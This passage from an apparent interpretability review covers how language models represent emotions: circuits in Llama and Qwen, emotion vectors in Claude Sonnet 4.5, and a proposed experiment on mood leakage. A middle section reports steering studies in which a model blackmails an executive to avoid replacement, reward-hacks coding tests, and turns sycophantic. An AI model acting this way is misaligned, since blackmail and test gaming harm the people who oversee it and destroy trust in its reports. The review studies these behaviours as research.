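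Nobody has shown that expression leakage works this way. The mood was relevant in the party stories, unlike the red hat, but it is irrelevant in the prompt about keys. The heads also attended to the comma associated with the right person. For the lost keys to make the text about someone else's passion more negative, a head would have to attend to the wrong person's mood.

### Emotion circuits

Classifying text as positive or negative does not distinguish anger from fear, which are both negative but lead to different text. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, and told it to avoid emotion words. The Llama model then replied to each of the 480 texts six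 times, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger."

For each text $n$ and emotion $e$, the researchers took the vector $x_{n,e}$ at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average over the six emotions:

$$d_{n,e} = x_{n,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} x_{n,e'}$$

They averaged these differences over all the texts, centred the results and scaled them to length 1, which gave one direction per emotion in each layer. The subtraction cancels the content of the scenario, which is the same in all six prompts, but not the emotion word in the instruction. A simple classifier could separate the six emotions perfectly in the first layer, so the early directions may represent little more than that word.

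Next, Wang and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons and attention heads in each layer by how much they contribute to an emotion's direction. An MLP neuron, one of the numbers between the MLP's two matrices, adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so its contribution is the activation times the dot product of that vector with the emotion direction. For attention heads, they set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how far the emotion score fell.

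In Llama, removing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the emotion score on new texts, and removing more had little further effect. Removing the top heads produced a similar pattern, while removing random neurons and heads made almost no difference. The results for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are less clear. The table shows the change in its emotion score, averaged over the six emotions.

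| Removed from each layer | Top neurons | Random neurons | Top heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −143 | −0.3 | −201 | −171 |
| 4 | −214 | −0.4 | −312 | −210 |
| 8 | −298 | −0.8 | −512 | −323 |

The top neurons clearly matter more than random ones. The evidence that the top-ranked heads matter more is much weaker, since removing random heads lowered the score by more than half as much in every row. With one head removed per layer, random removal lowered the score slightly more (−129 compared with −107). In Qwen, the effect isn't concentrated in a few neurons, because removing 512 per layer lowered the score by 807, nearly four times as much as removing four. In both models, the score measures the residual stream, so these removals don't show that the replies became less emotional.

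Wang and colleagues then combined the top neurons and heads into a circuit for each emotion, with a budget of ten components for every attention or MLP block, or 560 in Llama. To make the model express an emotion without being instructed to, they added the typical activity for that emotion to the circuit. They compared this with prompting and with steering, which adds a multiple of the emotion direction to the residual stream. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of each reply matched the target emotion.

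| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Steering along the direction | 91.2% | 32.5% |
| Circuit | 99.7% | 66.2% |

In Llama, the circuit beat a plain instruction by less than a point, and much of its lead over steering came from surprise, which steering produced only 68% of the time. In Qwen, the circuit did far worse than an instruction, even though the researchers had doubled its strength, and it produced anger in only 18% of replies. The researchers suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist steering towards negative emotions, but the circuit produced disgust every time, so this resistance can't be the whole explanation.

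In Llama, the circuits for different emotions had an average overlap of 0.45 in their attention heads but only 0.06 in their neurons. The heads may carry information about emotion in general, while the neurons determine the specific emotion. If so, switching off these heads to suppress an unwanted emotion could also weaken emotions the user asked for.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied a much more capable model and a wider range of emotions. The researchers began with 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion, and was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, then averaged the results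 over all the stories for that emotion. They subtracted the average across emotions and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues differ from one another. They call the resulting vectors emotion vectors.

In documents unrelated to the stories, the vectors became active on passages that expressed or implied the matching emotion. They also responded to changes in meaning when the wording barely changed. As the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking increased, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell.

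The 171 vectors differed most in whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, and this difference correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and up to 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, two small open models. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this structure unsurprising because a much simpler representation of the emotion words might also show it.

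### Whose emotion the vectors represent

An emotion vector can represent the emotion of the user, a fictional character or the assistant, whichever matters for the next words. In a story, it represents the character's emotion. In a chat, it represents the user's emotion during the user's message and the planned tone of the reply once the reply begins.

Claude does not simply copy the user's mood into its answer. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's, such as one from a user who is nervous about AI. Activity at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with activity at the colon just before the reply. The emotion in the reply correlated at 0.87 with activity at the colon and at 0.59 with activity at the end of the user's message.

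In dialogues, the researchers found a second set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is not speaking, which point in almost unrelated directions to the first set. Both sets work the same way for the user, the assistant and two invented people, so neither is specific to the assistant's emotion.

The Claude study also searched for a lasting emotional state, one that stays active while a character talks about something else. A classifier trained to detect this state picked the correct emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of scene. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The study suggests that the model may instead store emotional information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed. This would fit the summarization that Tigges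 and colleagues found, but it is a conjecture, and the study doesn't identify attention heads that do the retrieval.

One test comes close to showing expression leakage. A user says that things in their marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the two versions differed mainly at "hard" and "good". In late layers, a small difference in the "happy" vector continued through the description of the party, and the difference was large at the colon before the reply. So a mood can persist in the vectors of later, neutral words. This is not quite leakage, because trouble in a marriage is relevant to an anniversary party and a good adviser would take it into account.

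Another test, however, suggests that a model can keep different people's emotions separate. It used 16 short texts in which two people had different emotions. When the text later referred to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. Such a model should be less likely to let one person's lost keys affect another person's passion. Yet Chen and colleagues found that an unrelated concept leaked from Henry to Michael in all nine of their models, and a model could represent correctly who is sad while still writing a sadder text about everyone.

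### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude by adding emotion vectors to its residual stream, to test whether the vectors affect behaviour, which their activity alone doesn't show. When the model chose between pairs of activities, steering with "blissful" while it read an activity raised that activity's Elo rating, a score based on its wins, by 212 points on average. On the standard Elo scale, that would raise an activity's chance of beating an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

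Two further experiments examined misconduct. In the first, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is due to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test. In the second, the model is asked to write code that passes tests it cannot pass honestly. It can either admit failure or cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

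| Test and steering strength | Less "desperate" | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | More "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, 0.05 | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Reward hacking, 0.1 | about 5% | about 70% | about 65% | about 10% |

Steering strength is given as a fraction of the residual stream's average norm. Without steering, the model chose blackmail 22% of the time. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect depends on more than whether an emotion is positive or negative. In a test of sycophancy, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with users' doubtful claims, and steering away from them made it harsher.

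When steering with "desperate" led the model to cheat, its written reasoning could still look calm and methodical. Measuring only the mood of the output, as Köprü and colleagues did for expression leakage, would miss this effect.

These rates don't show what an emotional sentence in a prompt would do. The researchers steered the model throughout each test, and they didn't measure how much an unrelated sentence changes the activity of the same vectors. Among six versions of the blackmail prompt, those with more "desperate" activity led to more blackmail, but the versions may also have differed in other ways that affected the result.

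Steering can also have unintended effects. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every model size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but also made Qwen models produce Chinese tokens.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of an emotional person and depends on these vectors. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. To predict what a grieving character will say, a model needs some representation of grief, whether or not the model has experiences. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes the same distinction but argues that the vocabulary of human psychology is still useful for predicting what a model will do.

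### Attention to emotional words

Two studies measured attention to emotional text directly. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examined 200 replies to emotional messages. While the model wrote a reply, only 5.8% of its attention went to the user's message, and most of the rest went to formatting tokens and the marker at the start of the text. Within the message, each emotional token received 1.89 times as much attention as each other token, with a peak at layer 13. Part of that difference may arise because the other tokens include words such as "the" and "of".

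*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise a passage's emotion from the model's attention patterns alone, with 86% accuracy. Passages with different emotions probably also differ in subject and sentence structure, which would affect attention too. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't show that the differences in attention changed the model's output.

### Tracing an unrelated mood to individual heads

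No published study appears to have traced the effect of an unrelated emotional sentence to particular attention heads. Tigges and colleagues identified heads that carry relevant sentiment, and Wang and colleagues ranked heads that respond to an instruction to be emotional. Kukreja and colleagues ranked heads by their response to irrelevant text, but that text was emotionally neutral. An experiment could combine the three approaches.

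A test would need sentences that differ in mood and as little else as possible. Changing one word keeps the number of tokens the same, so every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the others.

| Text before "Her passion is" | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| I had my keys on the way here. | A sentence with little mood |
| I lost my keys on the way here. | A negative mood |
| I found my keys on the way here. | A positive mood |

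The researchers would first choose a set of gloomy next words and a set of cheerful ones, then measure the difference between the two sets' average logits. If this difference were the same with "lost" as with "had" over many such prompts, there would be no effect of mood to trace.

If the results differed, the researchers would patch each head's output from the "had" prompt into the "lost" prompt and record how much the difference shrank. Patching separately at the full stop, at each word of "Her passion is", and at combinations of these positions would show which ones carry the mood. Patching only along the sentiment direction would help separate the mood from other differences between losing keys and having them. Patching along directions for individual emotions would show whether the same heads carry fear and anger.

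Researchers would then need to test the selected heads on new sentences and new subjects, comparing them with other heads from the same layers. Applying the same patches to factual questions and requests for advice would show whether the heads that make a story darker also change answers. Comparing these heads with the entrainment and intrusion heads would show whether mood acts through different heads. Researchers should run the search on both an instruction-tuned model and its base version.

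Researchers should also test the edited model on the prompt "I lost my keys on the way here. I feel", where the mood is relevant. If the edit also removes the gloom from this continuation, it has made the model worse at recognising that someone is upset.
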